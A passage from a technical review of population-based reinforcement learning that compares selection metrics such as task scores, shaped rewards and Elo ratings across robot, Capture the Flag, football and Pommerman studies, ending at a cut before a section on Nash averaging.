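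The path-following metric also had a weakness. Its formula includes the radius within which a waypoint counts as reached, and the search could tune that radius. A larger radius raises the score without improving the driving. The tuned radius was a modest 37 centimetres, and a real robot later followed an 80-metre path three times without a collision, so there is no sign that the loophole did harm. It is still safer to keep every quantity that defines success out of the search.

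### Two selection metrics on the same four bodies

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning*, by Faust, Francis and Mehta, applies the method to simulated bodies and contains the most direct comparison of selection metrics for this design. Its tasks are Ant, Walker and Humanoid, in which a body has to travel, and Humanoid Standup, in which it has to get up from the ground. The experiments used two training algorithms, PPO and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), with up to 1,000 agents per search.

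The standard reward for these tasks adds bonuses for achievement (speed or height) and for staying alive, and subtracts penalties for effort and, in some tasks, impacts. The search varied the weights on these terms and scored each trained agent over 50 episodes by one of two metrics. One was a task objective, which was height reached for Standup and distance travelled for the other tasks. The other was the standard return, which is the total reward under the benchmark's usual weights, regardless of the weights used in training. Both metrics use the same formula for every agent, so inflating the weights does not by itself raise an agent's score.

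A comparison search kept the reward fixed and tuned learning hyperparameters such as the learning rate. With distance or height as the metric, tuning the reward beat this search on all four tasks under SAC, and on Walker and Humanoid under PPO. Most margins were small, but on Humanoid, the most complex of the walking bodies, the gain under SAC was 489%, or nearly six times the distance. A second Humanoid figure, 64%, presumably refers to PPO.

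The best weights fit the idea that a good reward depends on the learning algorithm. On Humanoid, with distance as the metric, the best SAC agent trained with a weight of 0.91 on speed and 0.34 on impacts, while the PPO agent that travelled farthest trained with only 0.19 on speed and 0.84 on impacts. Each pair is the best result of a single search, so luck may account for part of the difference.

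When the researchers scored each set of agents on both metrics, agents selected on the standard return had the highest standard return in 13 of 16 conditions, as expected. Selecting on the simple task objective sacrificed little performance, and the designer did not have to choose a set of weights by hand. On Humanoid, agents selected on distance went farthest under both algorithms, and on the other tasks the two selection methods did about equally well.

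The videos of the stand-up task show a difference that is not visible in the scores. The agent selected on the standard return jumped and fell in a loop, while the agent selected on height rose steadily to just above kneeling and stayed there. This does not establish that the task objective was better, because the looping SAC agent was the only one that ever stood up fully. If the intended skill is to stand and remain standing, each agent learned only part of it. A metric for that skill would have to include duration, such as the number of seconds spent above standing height, because peak height alone would reward a jump.

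Faust, Francis and Mehta, like Chiang and colleagues, trained every agent from scratch and copied no network weights. Their results are therefore evidence about selection metrics, but not about population-based training itself. The difference matters because they computed the metric once, after training had finished, whereas population-based training computes it many times during training, when a good reward may not yet have improved the task outcome.

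### Tuning the reward and the learner together

Population-based training usually mutates reward weights and learning hyperparameters in the same run. Dierkes and colleagues tested whether tuning both is worth the larger search, again with fresh agents and a separate task objective. The four tasks were landing a spacecraft quickly, walking far as an Ant or a Humanoid, and wiping dirt off a table with a robot arm. In a preliminary study of the lander, they varied one reward weight and one hyperparameter at a time over a 100 × 100 grid. The best weight on distance from the landing pad changed a lot with the hyperparameters, while the best weight on tilting hardly changed.

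The table gives median task scores. Lower is better for the lander and higher is better elsewhere.

| Task and algorithm | Defaults | Reward weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
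| Wiping, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |

Tuning both was best or close to best in every row, and it needed little extra computing time. On Humanoid, tuning only the reward beat tuning only the hyperparameters by 8% with SAC, but did worse with PPO. The two studies used different simulators, search ranges and starting values, so the 489% gain looks specific to one set-up rather than typical of reward tuning.

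Dierkes and colleagues also tried a metric that subtracts the standard deviation of the task score from its mean, which ranks a steady agent above an erratic one with the same average. When both sets of parameters were tuned on Humanoid under SAC, the typical variation between episodes fell from 12% of the score to 1%, and the median score rose slightly, from 6,033 to 6,103. The penalty did not improve stability on the wiping task. Designers can therefore include reliability directly in the selection metric, without inventing a reward term for it.

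### Rewards written by language models

The searches above adjust multipliers on terms that a person wrote. Recent systems have a language model write the terms as well. *R^2E* (2026) traces the current approach to Eureka. In each Eureka cycle, a language model writes several reward functions as code, reinforcement learning trains an agent on each, and the model revises the code using the training results. This is the structure Singh and colleagues described, with a language model supplying the candidates. *R^2E* divides the writing among parallel roles so that the candidates differ more. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) evolves the code of the learning rule itself.

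*EvoNav* (2026) applies the approach to robots that navigate among people. It starts from a simple template with a large bonus for success, a penalty for collision and a term for distance to the goal. The language model then mutates and combines promising versions. In the first of three stages, the model uses a correlation score for each candidate. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) argues that such systems produce complicated reward code and need long searches because they treat a task as a single whole. It instead splits the task into short subtasks and writes a simple reward for each.

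The amount of training needed to judge a candidate limits how faithful the selection can be. *MLREF* (2026), which covers 17 simulated tasks of walking and handling objects, trains agents for 3,000 epochs, or rounds of training, in each iteration of its search. Only the final reward function gets a full test, with 20,000 epochs and five random seeds. The longer test measures the winner more reliably, but it cannot recover a discarded reward function that looked poor after 3,000 epochs and would have done better after 20,000. The search is therefore biased towards quick gains, as ordinary population-based training is when it selects learning rates.

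Flaws in the task score also matter more when the search is over free-form code. Such a search can reach many more behaviours than a search over four multipliers, so it is more likely to hit a flaw by accident.

### When every worker scores zero

The main practical drawback of selecting on outcomes occurs early in training. If the task is hard, every worker scores zero at first, so the metric cannot rank them. Truncation selection still replaces the bottom 20% with copies of the top 20%, but membership in both groups is arbitrary. Each replacement discards a worker that might have been the first to succeed.

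In the stand-up task, success means reaching a height of about 1.4 metres, which few agents did. The results of 1,000 training runs clustered instead at about 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75 metres, where agents had probably learned to sit up or rise to one knee. With a pass mark of 1.4 metres, all of these would count as equal failures. Faust, Francis and Mehta selected on height because it ranks a kneeling body above a sitting one. However, a metric with partial credit can also reward behaviour that doesn't lead to success, and the agents that settled into a crouch may be an example.

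Varying the difficulty of the task can also give a usable ranking. Chiang and colleagues could select agents simply on whether they reached the goal, because some of the random goals were close and unobstructed and even weak agents reached a few. The success rate over a mix of easy and hard cases rises gradually as agents improve, even though each case is scored pass or fail.

*DexPBT* (Petrenko, Allshire and colleagues, 2023) combined partial credit with varying difficulty in a true population, copying weights and mutating rewards. Its simulated robots have one or two arms, each with a four-fingered hand. Their tasks are to pick up an object and hold it at a target position, throw it into a container, or move it through a series of positions and orientations. The task outcome is the number of successes before the first failure, up to 50.

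The shaped reward guides the hand through reaching the object, lifting it and moving it to its target, mostly one stage at a time. For reaching and moving, the agent receives reward only when it brings the distance below its previous minimum in that attempt, so it cannot collect reward by hovering near the target.

For holding and reorientation, the final standard is a position error of at most 1 centimetre, which an untrained hand almost never meets. Each worker therefore starts with a tolerance ε of 7.5 centimetres. When it manages more than three successes in a row, its tolerance shrinks by 10%, and twenty such cuts bring it to 1 centimetre. This is a curriculum, a sequence of tasks of rising difficulty. It keeps the scores above zero but makes them incomparable, since ten successes at 7.5 centimetres may take less skill than two at 1 centimetre. Petrenko and colleagues solved this with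 a metric in two stages:

- while ε > 1 cm: (7.5 − ε)/6.5 + 0.01 × successes
- once ε = 1 cm: 1 + successes

A worker with 20 successes at a tolerance of 7.5 centimetres scores 0.20, one with 2 successes at 4 centimetres scores 0.56, and one with 2 successes at 1 centimetre scores 3. The score depends mostly on the curriculum level until a worker reaches the 1-centimetre standard, after which it depends only on the number of successes.

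Under the first stage's formula, the tolerance never loosens again, so a worker that passes a level by luck, or passes it and then deteriorates, keeps most of its rank. The second stage corrects this weakness because it depends on current successes at a fixed standard.

Petrenko and colleagues also delayed selection until after 200 million steps, to prevent copies of one lucky worker from filling the population, and exempted each mutated worker for 50 million steps while it adapted. The bottom 30% copied workers from the top 30%, and the middle 40% kept their network weights but mutated their hyperparameters and reward weights.

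With eight workers, population-based training with selection on the task outcome beat the best of eight independent runs in every scenario. On one-armed reorientation, none of the independent runs reached the 1-centimetre standard. A population of 32 workers, trained for twice as long, averaged more than 42 successes out of 50 at its best. The comparison shows that the method works as a whole, but it does not isolate the effect of the selection metric, because no population in the study selected on shaped reward.

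In the best two-armed reorientation agent, all five mutated reward weights had risen, by between 11% and 50%. Chance is enough to explain increases of this size. Raising all the weights together brought no advantage, because the selection metric did not depend on them and the learning algorithm rescaled returns. In a population selected on its own returns, such a rise would suggest inflation.

Selecting on successes alone also had side effects. The best worker in the largest population sometimps put the object down on the table, turned it there and picked it up again, which is slower but avoids dropping it. This is a good way to place the object correctly, but it avoids the problem of turning it within the hand. The policies also drove the simulated joints so hard that they might damage a real robot. The reward penalized fast movement, but the selection metric had no term for wear.

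### Setting the metric in software

In Isaac Sim's robotics library, whose population-based training follows *DexPBT*, the user sets the selection metric in one line of a configuration file. The metric can be any quantity that the environment logs, and the software ranks workers by it. Choosing the shaped reward takes no more effort than choosing consecutive successes, so users can easily make this choice without noticing.

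Its replacement rule, which does not replace workers close to the population mean, also handles ties better than fixed percentages do. In the example configuration, a worker can be replaced only if it trails the mean by more than 0.1 standard deviations or 0.025, whichever is larger. If all eight workers score zero, nothing changes. If one worker starts to succeed while the other seven remain at zero, the mean is an eighth of that worker's score, so the seven can be replaced only once the leader averages more than 0.2 consecutive successes. A single fluke in thousands of simulated episodes will not trigger copying. However, the fixed margin has to suit the scale of the metric. With a metric that runs from 0 to 0.02, no worker could trail the mean by 0.025, and selection would never start.

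Competitive games partly avoid the zero-score problem, because one of two incompetent teams can still win. Training relied on this for both the Capture the Flag agents, whose internal rewards evolved under selection on match results, and simulated footballers, whose shaping weights evolved.

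## Selecting on match wins: the Capture the Flag agents

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018), Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues at DeepMind trained 30 agents to play Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Each agent learned from rewards for events such as picking up a flag, with its own weights for those events. Selection was based on estimates of which agents would win matches, not on these rewards. *Science* published a later version of the study in 2019.

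### The game

The researchers used a modified version of Quake III Arena, a first-person shooter, inside DeepMind Lab. Two teams of two start from bases at opposite ends of a map. To score a capture, a player touches the flag in the opposing base, carries it home and runs into the home flag, which has to be in its place at that moment. Players can tag opponents with a laser-like gadget. A tagged player drops any flag it was carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

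Each worker saw an 84 × 84 pixel image from its own viewpoint and picked one of 540 combined actions 15 times a second, or 4,500 times per match. Teammates could not communicate outside the game. A program generated a new maze for every indoor match, while outdoor matches drew from 1,000 prepared landscapes, with ten reserved for evaluation. Each worker trained for two billion steps, or about 450,000 matches, equivalent to four years of continuous play.

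### Two objectives with different horizons

Jaderberg and colleagues write the objective of each worker's reinforcement learning as

J_inner = E[ Σₜ γᵗ w(ρₜ) ],

where ρₜ is the game event at step t, w is the worker's own table of rewards for events, and γ is the discount factor. The average runs over maps and over the other three players in the match. The outer objective, which population-based training pursues by changing w and the learning hyperparameters, is

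J_outer = E[ P(the worker's team wins) ].

The discount factor was 0.99 per step. At 15 steps a second, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 22% of its value, and a reward one minute away for about 0.01%. The learning algorithm therefore trains each worker to collect rewards that arrive within seconds. The outer objective has no discount, so a capture in the first minute counts as much as one in the last.

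This difference helps explain why the match result makes a poor training reward. At the first step, a win 4,500 steps later has a discounted value of about 2 × 10⁻²⁰. Even without discounting, the algorithm would have to determine which of thousands of actions contributed to a single match result. Selection avoids that problem because it compares whole workers, which does not require identifying the actions that won the match.

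### Thirteen events

The inner objective needs more frequent rewards, which can be attached to thirteen events in the game's scoring system. The table lists the sign of each event's initial reward for a worker and the points Quake III Arena awards for that event. The researchers used the Quake points as a hand-set reward for comparison agents.

| Event | Starting sign | Quake's points |
|---|---|---|
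| I captured the flag | + | 6 |
| I picked up the flag | + | 1 |
| I returned the flag | + | 1 |
| Teammate captured the flag | + | 5 |
| Teammate picked up the flag | + | 0 |
| Teammate returned the flag | + | 0 |
| I tagged an opponent with the flag | + | 2 |
| I tagged an opponent without the flag | + | 1 |
| An opponent tagged me with the flag | − | 0 |
| An opponent tagged me without the flag | − | 0 |
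| Opponents captured the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents picked up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents returned the flag | − | 0 |

The starting size of the weights came from a log-uniform distribution between 0.1 and 10, so a value between 0.1 and 1 was as likely as one between 1 and 10. Two workers could start with rewards that differed by a factor of 100 for the same play. If the researchers had ranked workers by their own returns, the random starting weights would have decided which workers were copied in the first rounds.

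When a worker copied another, it took the other's network weights, reward table and hyperparameters. Each inherited reward weight and hyperparameter then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%, up or down, except a setting for the network's slower clock, which the program redrew from its original range. With thirteen reward weights, about half of all copies (1 − 0.95¹³ = 49%) had at least one changed. This was much milder than in the 2017 game experiments, where every copied hyperparameter changed. After copying, the worker played 1,000 matches before it could change again, which gave its policy time to adapt to the new rewards.

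Multiplying a weight by 0.8 or 1.2 cannot change its sign, so selection could adjust how much a pick-up was worth compared with a tag, but it could never reward one of the "bad" events, even if seeking that event would have helped. The designers encoded their knowledge of the game in the thirteen signs. *Capture the Flag* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2019), DeepMind's account for general readers, describes the agents as learning from one signal per match, whether their team won. That accurately describes only the outer objective.

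The reward weight for picking up the opponents' flag was large early in training and later fell, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for conceding a capture both doubled. This shift makes sense for a population selected on wins, since a pick-up only helps win the match if a capture follows, and a conceded capture can lose it. Home-base defence also became more common towards the end of training, in line with the larger penalty.

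However, the doubling alone is weak evidence of selection. A line of descent that copied at every opportunity would go through about 450 rounds and collect about 22 changes to each weight. That many random 20% changes would often double or halve a weight. If the same weights rose in repeated runs, that would show that selection caused the increase.

### Rating players who only play in teams

The selection metric was an Elo rating. Since each side in a match has two players, Jaderberg and colleagues needed a version for teams, and they assumed that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. If ψᵢ is the rating of worker i, and mᵢ is the number of times i appears in the blue team minus the number of times it appears in the red team, then

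P(blue beats red) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Σᵢ ψᵢmᵢ / 400)).

If workers rated 1,100 and 1,000 play against workers rated 1,050 and 950, the team ratings sum to 2,100 and 2,000. For this difference of 100, the formula gives the first team a 64% chance of winning.

The ratings themselves come from fitting this formula to match results. With y = 1 for a blue win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a red win, the fit looks for the ratings that maximise

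Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ]

over all recorded matches. The fit can tell teammates apart because partners change from match to match. A worker whose teams do better than expected, given everyone else on the field, ends up with a higher rating. Only differences affect the probabilities, so the researchers pinned one of the game's scripted opponents, Bot 4, at 1,000 points to make the scale readable in their evaluations.

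To decide whether one worker should copy another, the program estimated what would happen if two copies of worker i met two copies of worker j. Here mᵢ = 2 and mⱼ = −2, so the sum in the exponent is 2(ψᵢ − ψⱼ) and the formula becomes

P(i, i beat j, j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(ψᵢ − ψⱼ) / 200)).

Doubling the number of players doubles the effect of each rating point. The table compares this with a match in which the teams differ in only one player.

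| Rating gap between the two workers | Chance of winning if one player differs | Chance of winning if both players differ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 53% |
| 31 | 54% | 59% |
| 74 | 60% | 70% |
| 100 | 64% | 76% |
| 200 | 76% | 91% |

Each training match had four different workers, because the program drew the players without replacement. Two identical players never shared a team, except for a worker and its own recent copy. The prediction that guided copying was therefore about a match that had not taken place, and it relied on the assumption that ratings add.

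That assumption can fail. A worker that always guards its own base might earn a high rating in mixed teams because it partners well with attackers. The formula would then predict that two such workers make a strong pair, even though they would never score. In this study the assumption seems to have done little harm, since pairs of the final agent played well together in later tests. A designer whose agents have more specialised roles would have reason to check it by running matches between identical pairs.

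### The 70% threshold

Truncation selection copies in every round, since there is always a bottom 20%. The Capture the Flag workers used a threshold instead. From time to time, the program paired a worker with another from the population and estimated the chance that two copies of the first would beat two copies of the second. It triggered copying if the estimate passed a 70% threshold.

The most natural version of this rule is that the weaker worker copies the stronger one when the stronger has at least a 70% chance of winning. The gap this requires follows from the formula for identical pairs:

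0.7 = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/200)), so 10^(−d/200) = 3/7, and d = 200 × log₁₀(7/3) ≈ 74 points.

In the preprint, copying instead happens if an agent's estimated chance of winning is "less than 70%", and "the losing agent" then copies the better one. Taken literally, this covers every worker that trails at all, even by a single rating point, because a chance of 49% is also less than 70%. IEEE Spectrum, reporting on the *Science* article, describes a third rule, in which the weaker worker copies if its chance is less than 70% as high as the other's. Its chance must then be below about 41% (0.41 / 0.59 ≈ 0.7), which corresponds to a rating gap of 31 points.

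The 74-point version is the most likely, because a threshold that any gap can pass would serve no purpose. But the choice matters to anyone who repeats the experiment. Under the literal rule, workers of nearly equal strength overwrite each other because of small errors in their ratings. Under the 74-point rule, copying stops once all workers are within 74 points of each other, and small improvements in the reward weights no longer spread.

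### Choosing opponents by rating

The ratings had a second job. For each training match, the program drew one worker at random and then chose three others, favouring those of similar strength. A candidate that the first worker would beat with probability P got a weight proportional to

exp( −(P − 0.5)² / (2σ²) ), with σ = 1/6.

A candidate as strong as the worker had a weight of 1. A candidate the worker would beat 70% of the time had a weight of about 0.49, one it would beat 90% of the time about 0.06, and one it would almost always beat about 0.01. The program then split the four players into teams at random, so the weights affected the choice of teammates as well as opponents.

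Workers learn more from evenly balanced matches, because a worker that wins or loses every time gets little information about which of its actions were good. But balanced matches also make the raw win rate useless as a selection metric, since a strong worker that mostly meets strong players wins about half its matches, and so does a weak worker that mostly meets weak ones. The outer objective, applied as written, has the same weakness because it averages over these same matched players. Ratings correct for the strength of the other players in a worker's matches, so the program compared ratings instead of win rates.

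### What each component added

Jaderberg and colleagues trained several agents that each lacked some part of the full design. Two learned by self-play, with copies of one agent filling all four places in a match. The others learned in populations of 30.

The simplest agent's only reward was +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss at the end of each match. It learned nothing, and its rating stayed close to a random agent's. The second agent, trained by self-play with Quake's points as its reward, did learn, but it levelled off below the strong human players. The third agent kept Quake's points and replaced self-play with the population. The fourth also replaced Quake's points with the evolved reward tables.

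The full agent, named For The Win, added a different network. One part updated at every step, another updated only every 5 to 20 steps, and both could use an external memory. In Jaderberg and colleagues' plot of its rating over training, the agent passed the average human after about 100,000 matches and the strong human after about 180,000. Its final rating was close to 1,600, compared with about 500 for the random agent.

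A rating measures strength relative to other players. To get an absolute measure, the researchers also placed pairs of identical agents on new indoor maps with no opponents and counted the flags they captured. The agents had never trained on this version of the game.

| Agent | Training partners and opponents | Training reward | Flags per match without opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with game points | copies of itself | Quake's points | 9 |
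| Population with game points | 30 workers | Quake's points | 14 |
| Population with evolved rewards | 30 workers | evolved tables | 23 |
| Full agent | 30 workers | evolved tables | 37 |

The game's scripted bots, which can see the whole map, managed 14 flags. Agents trained specifically on this task managed 44 with the full network and 30 with the simpler one, which gives a rough upper limit for each network. The full agent reached 84% of its network's limit, although nobody had trained or selected it for the task. This is good evidence that winning matches had required skill in finding flags and sharing out the work. The test does not measure defending or tagging.

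### Why the ablations do not compare selection metrics

The researchers varied the training reward, the opponents and the network, but they selected on Elo in every population in this series. The rise from 14 flags to 23 is therefore a difference between two training rewards under the same selection metric. It cannot show that selecting on wins beats selecting on game points, or on the difference between captures made and conceded.

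Even as a comparison of rewards, that step combines two changes. Quake's points include no penalties, so a worker training on them loses nothing when the other team scores. The evolved tables contained five penalties before any selection took place. The researchers did not report results for a population with fixed weights of equal size on all thirteen events, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the penalties and how much from evolution.

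The step from self-play to a population also changed several things at once. It made partners and opponents more varied, and it introduced copying between workers and the tuning of hyperparameters such as the learning rate.

The case for selecting on wins in this game therefore rests more on argument than on experiment. The alternative is to select on Quake's points, using the same points table for every worker so that none can inflate its score. A capture earns a team 12 points: one for the pick-up, six for the scorer and five for the teammate. A team that defends well and wins 1–0 gets 12 points from captures, while a team that loses 8–10 in a match without any defence gets 96. Selecting on points would therefore favour matches with little defence, and two workers that both neglected their bases would raise each other's scores. Selecting on wins avoids this problem because one team can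 win only if the other loses.

The results are at least consistent with this argument. The match result did not work as a training reward for a single agent, yet a population that used it only to choose between workers became the strongest in the study. Selecting on wins does not change the fact that population-based training is greedy and favors quick gains, which Jaderberg and colleagues list among the limitations of their method.

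### Matches against people

To test whether the agents' skill extended beyond the population, the researchers invited 40 people with experience of first-person games to play in five tournaments of eight people each. Each person played two practice games against scripted bots and then seven matches on unfamiliar indoor maps, in random teams that mixed people, full agents and agents without the two-speed network. Participants did not know which kind of player they had been given and were not allowed to talk.

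Teams of two people captured on average 16 fewer flags per match than teams of two full agents. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and these mixed teams had a 5% chance of winning. In a survey, participants rated the agents as more collaborative than the other people. Seven matches per person were too few for reliable individual ratings, so the researchers pooled the top 20% of players as "strong" and the rest as "average".

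These matches tested the agents with partners and opponents that had played no part in their training or selection. Elo ratings within the population could have risen through tricks that work only on other members, but the agents beat people by 16 flags, so the ratings must have reflected more than such tricks.

Selecting on match wins rewards every ability that helps an agent win, including some that the designers may not have cared about. The agents tried to tag an opponent 258 milliseconds after it came into view and hit 80% of the time, compared with 559 milliseconds and 48% for people. But people saw a sharper image and had finer controls, and 17% of their successful tags were at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents. If the intended skills were teamwork and strategy, fast and accurate tagging could have raised the selection metric without improving either.

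The researchers tested in two ways how much the agents' success depended on reflexes. They first cancelled some of the agents' hits, without retraining, until accuracy fell to 40%. The agents still won 90% of matches against mid-level bots, down from 100%. For the later version of the study, they trained new agents that saw everything 267 milliseconds late. Strong human players won 21% of their matches against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. Reflexes therefore explain only part of the agents' success. The researchers dealt with the agents' reflex advantage by changing what the agents could do in the game, and left the selection metric alone. If they had added a penalty for quick reactions to the metric, they would have had to decide how many wins a fair reaction time is worth.

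### Two professional testers

Players in a tournament between strangers have little chance to study an opponent, so the researchers asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of full agents. The testers could talk to each other and play as many matches as they liked.

In the first test, the testers played every match on one complicated map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours they were winning consistently. They had watched which routes the agents preferred, mapped them, and coordinated their own runs to avoid them. IEEE Spectrum notes that this result appeared only in a supplementary document, not in the *Science* article.

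In the second test, the map changed every match, as it had in training. The testers won 25% of matches and drew 6.3%, even after a total of twelve hours of practice. They won 30% against the agents with delayed vision.

The agents presumably had the same habits in both tests, but the testers could exploit them only when the map stayed the same. The selection metric did not discourage these habits. The outer objective averages over maps, so a weakness on one map has very little effect on a worker's result, and indoor maps never repeated. Other workers therefore could not learn an opponent's favourite routes on a given map and exploit them, which is how a predictable worker would have lost rating points.

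Whether the testers' success counts as a failure of the agents depends on the skill the designers wanted. They wanted agents that could cope with any map, partner and opponent, and the 25% figure measures that better. For agents that will face the same people on the same map every day, the first test is the relevant one. An Elo rating could reflect that performance only if the rated matches included repeated games on fixed maps against opponents that adapt.

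## When a rating against the population misleads

An Elo rating measures an agent's success against the other agents in the pool, which is why the Capture the Flag ratings did not reflect the agents' predictable routes. A rating also depends on how many workers of each kind are in the pool, and those numbers keep changing as workers copy one another.

### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose ten workers play rock-paper-scissors: one always plays rock, one always plays paper and eight always play scissors. Every worker meets the other nine once, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. Rock beats the eight scissors workers and loses to paper, so it averages 8/9, or 0.89. Paper beats only rock and averages 1/9, or 0.11. Each scissors worker beats paper, loses to rock and draws with the other seven, so it averages 4.5/9, or 0.50.

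In rock-paper-scissors, rock scores well when most of the population plays scissors, even though it is no better a move than paper. Selecting on that score makes rock more common, and then paper scores highest. The table shows the average scores at three points in such a cycle.

| Population | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 rock, 1 paper, 8 scissors | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 8 rock, 1 paper, 1 scissors | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
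| 1 rock, 8 paper, 1 scissors | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.89 |

The score of a worker that plays rock throughout falls from 0.89 to 0.11. Selection favours the top scorer at every stage, but no worker becomes harder to beat.

The table assumes that one worker of each kind always survives. A rule that replaces the lowest scorer would delete paper in the first round, even though paper is the only worker that can beat rock. The population would then fill with rock, and every worker would score 0.50 until one happened to learn paper again.

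Elo ratings do not help. Fitting them to the first row of the table puts rock 342 points above scissors and paper 342 points below scissors. The 684-point gap between rock and paper predicts that rock beats paper 98% of the time, but rock always loses to paper.

Researchers in competitive coevolution, where programs evolve by playing each other, described this problem long before population-based training existed. Watson and Pollack (2001) distinguished a player's fitness relative to its current opponents from its absolute ability, and showed in games between simple numbers that selecting on relative fitness can make a population cycle. Selecting on relative fitness can also lead to over-specialisation, where workers learn to beat their current opponents but neglect skills they would need against others.

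Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, point out that an agent's Elo rating rises if someone adds copies of an agent it beats. They name population-based training, which routinely makes such copies, as a method at risk. The eight scissors workers could all descend from one that did well in an earlier round, and their number alone would make rock look strong.

### What a single number assumes

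Elo ratings assume that advantages add up along a chain. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the formula requires A to beat C 76% of the time. Balduzzi and colleagues show that Elo can reproduce a set of win probabilities exactly only if every three agents satisfy

log(p_AB / p_BA) + log(p_BC / p_CB) + log(p_CA / p_AC) = 0,

where p_AB is the probability that A beats B. A designer can compute this sum from match results. If it is far from zero for many trios, the ratings are hiding cycles.

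Strong programs can form such cycles too. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival Go program, Zen. One version of AlphaGo used a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Result | Actual frequency | Elo's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Value version beats policy version | 70% | 41% |
| Policy version beats Zen | 100% | 67% |
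| Zen beats value version | 60% | 42% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. Balduzzi and colleagues also tried a multidimensional Elo, which gives each agent a short vector of extra numbers to capture cycles, and it predicted the right favourite in all three. But selection still needs a single ranking to decide which agents to copy, and better predictions don't provide one. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes that extra copies of an agent can also distort multidimensional Elo.

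### Footballers selected on Elo

Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, trained a population of 32 simulated footballers with Elo as the selection metric. Each player is a sphere with two arms and a head, and it can accelerate, turn and jump. Matches are two against two and end at the first goal or after 45 seconds. Each training match used four players drawn at random from the population, so partners and opponents kept changing.

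After a match, each rating moved by K(s − ŝ), where s is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), ŝ is the result that the ratings predicted, and K sets the step size. A team's rating was the average of its members' ratings. Because single matches were noisy, the researchers set K to only 0.1. A win between equal teams moved a rating by 0.05 points, so a lead of 20 points took hundreds of matches.

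Workers became eligible for replacement after learning from 2 billion frames, and again after at least 400 million more. The program then compared the worker with one other, chosen at random. If the worker's expected win rate against the other was below 0.47, it took over the other's network weights. It also took over each hyperparameter and reward weight with a probability of one half, and each of these then had a 10% chance of mutating. The rating gap that triggers copying is

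d = 400 × log₁₀(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 21 points.

This threshold is low compared with the 70% used in Capture the Flag. It allows small improvements to spread, but it also lets a small advantage against the current pool decide which agent is copied. The waiting periods limited how often that could happen.

The shaped reward had four terms: rewards for scoring, for the player's speed towards the ball and for the ball's speed towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. The reward for the player's speed soon lost importance relative to the others. The penalty for conceding fell towards zero early on and rose again late in training, so the workers learned to score first and to defend later.

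As the weights changed, so did the play. Early in training, workers ran at the ball as fast as they could and teammates crowded around it. Later they spread out, and passes of more than 10 metres became as common as interceptions over that distance. The researchers also staged a situation in which a player had the ball, with two opponents ahead and a teammate to one side. In 100 attempts, a worker from early in training completed no passes with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other. A late version of the same worker completed 76 and 56, respectively.

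These counts do not depend on ratings, so they are independent evidence of real progress. Selecting on Elo moved the population away from ball chasing and towards teamwork, even though the shaped reward has no term for passing.

### Testing the footballers outside their population

Liu and colleagues had no scripted opponents or human players to test against, so they assembled a panel from ten teams trained earlier by various methods. The ten teams played a million matches. The researchers then used Nash averaging, which discounts near-duplicates, to select three of the teams, called A, B and C.

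Team B had the highest Elo rating of the ten, with 1,084 points. C was second with 1,069, and A was fifth with 1,016. Yet A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1% against C, and C won or drew 65.3% against A. Liu and colleagues write that Elo predicted a 62% win rate for B against A. The standard formula gives about 60% for that rating gap, but both figures favor B.

The draws matter more because Elo counts each one as half a win. If A won or drew 59.7% of the matches, B won 40.3%, and B would match the prediction if about 39% of the matches were draws. The percentages alone therefore do not prove that A was the better team or that the three teams form a cycle. The Nash weights are stronger evidence of a cycle, because a team that beat both others would have received all the weight, but the weight was spread over all three.

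The researchers then tested several versions of the training method against the panel. They also took the best team from each of five populations, judged by Elo within that population, and had the five teams play 50,000 matches. The top-rated version in this tournament gave its players a memory and a separate discount factor for each reward term. Measured against the panel, this version improved faster than the same design without separate discount factors but ended up weaker.

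Liu and colleagues conclude that their training populations were less varied than the panel. They also found that players with a memory did worse against the panel than players without one, and suggest that the memory had adapted to the habits of the players' own population. Both results are consistent with over-specialisation, but neither rules out other explanations. They did not train a population with a different selection metric, so the study cannot show how much selecting by Elo contributed.

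In a study of Pommerman, a game in which teams of two fight with bombs, ratings within the population were a poor guide to strength outside it. Huynh, Cao and Wu (2024), in *Multi-Agent Training for Pommerman*, trained five learning agents alongside three simple scripted ones and replaced any learner whose win rate fell below 45%. The learners' Elo ratings rose from 1,040 to 1,160 over 200 million steps. The trained agent won 88% to 99% of its matches against four outside agents that were rule-based or learning, but only 2% to 30% against six that searched ahead or communicated with their teammates.

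The 120-point gain did not indicate either figure. Some of the gain may also have come from more reliably beating the scripted agents, one of which never moves. The losses show that the rating had no fixed meaning beyond the eight agents that produced it. They are not a sign that the agents gamed the metric, because Huynh and colleagues regard search and communication as outside the scope of their study.

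### Nash averaging

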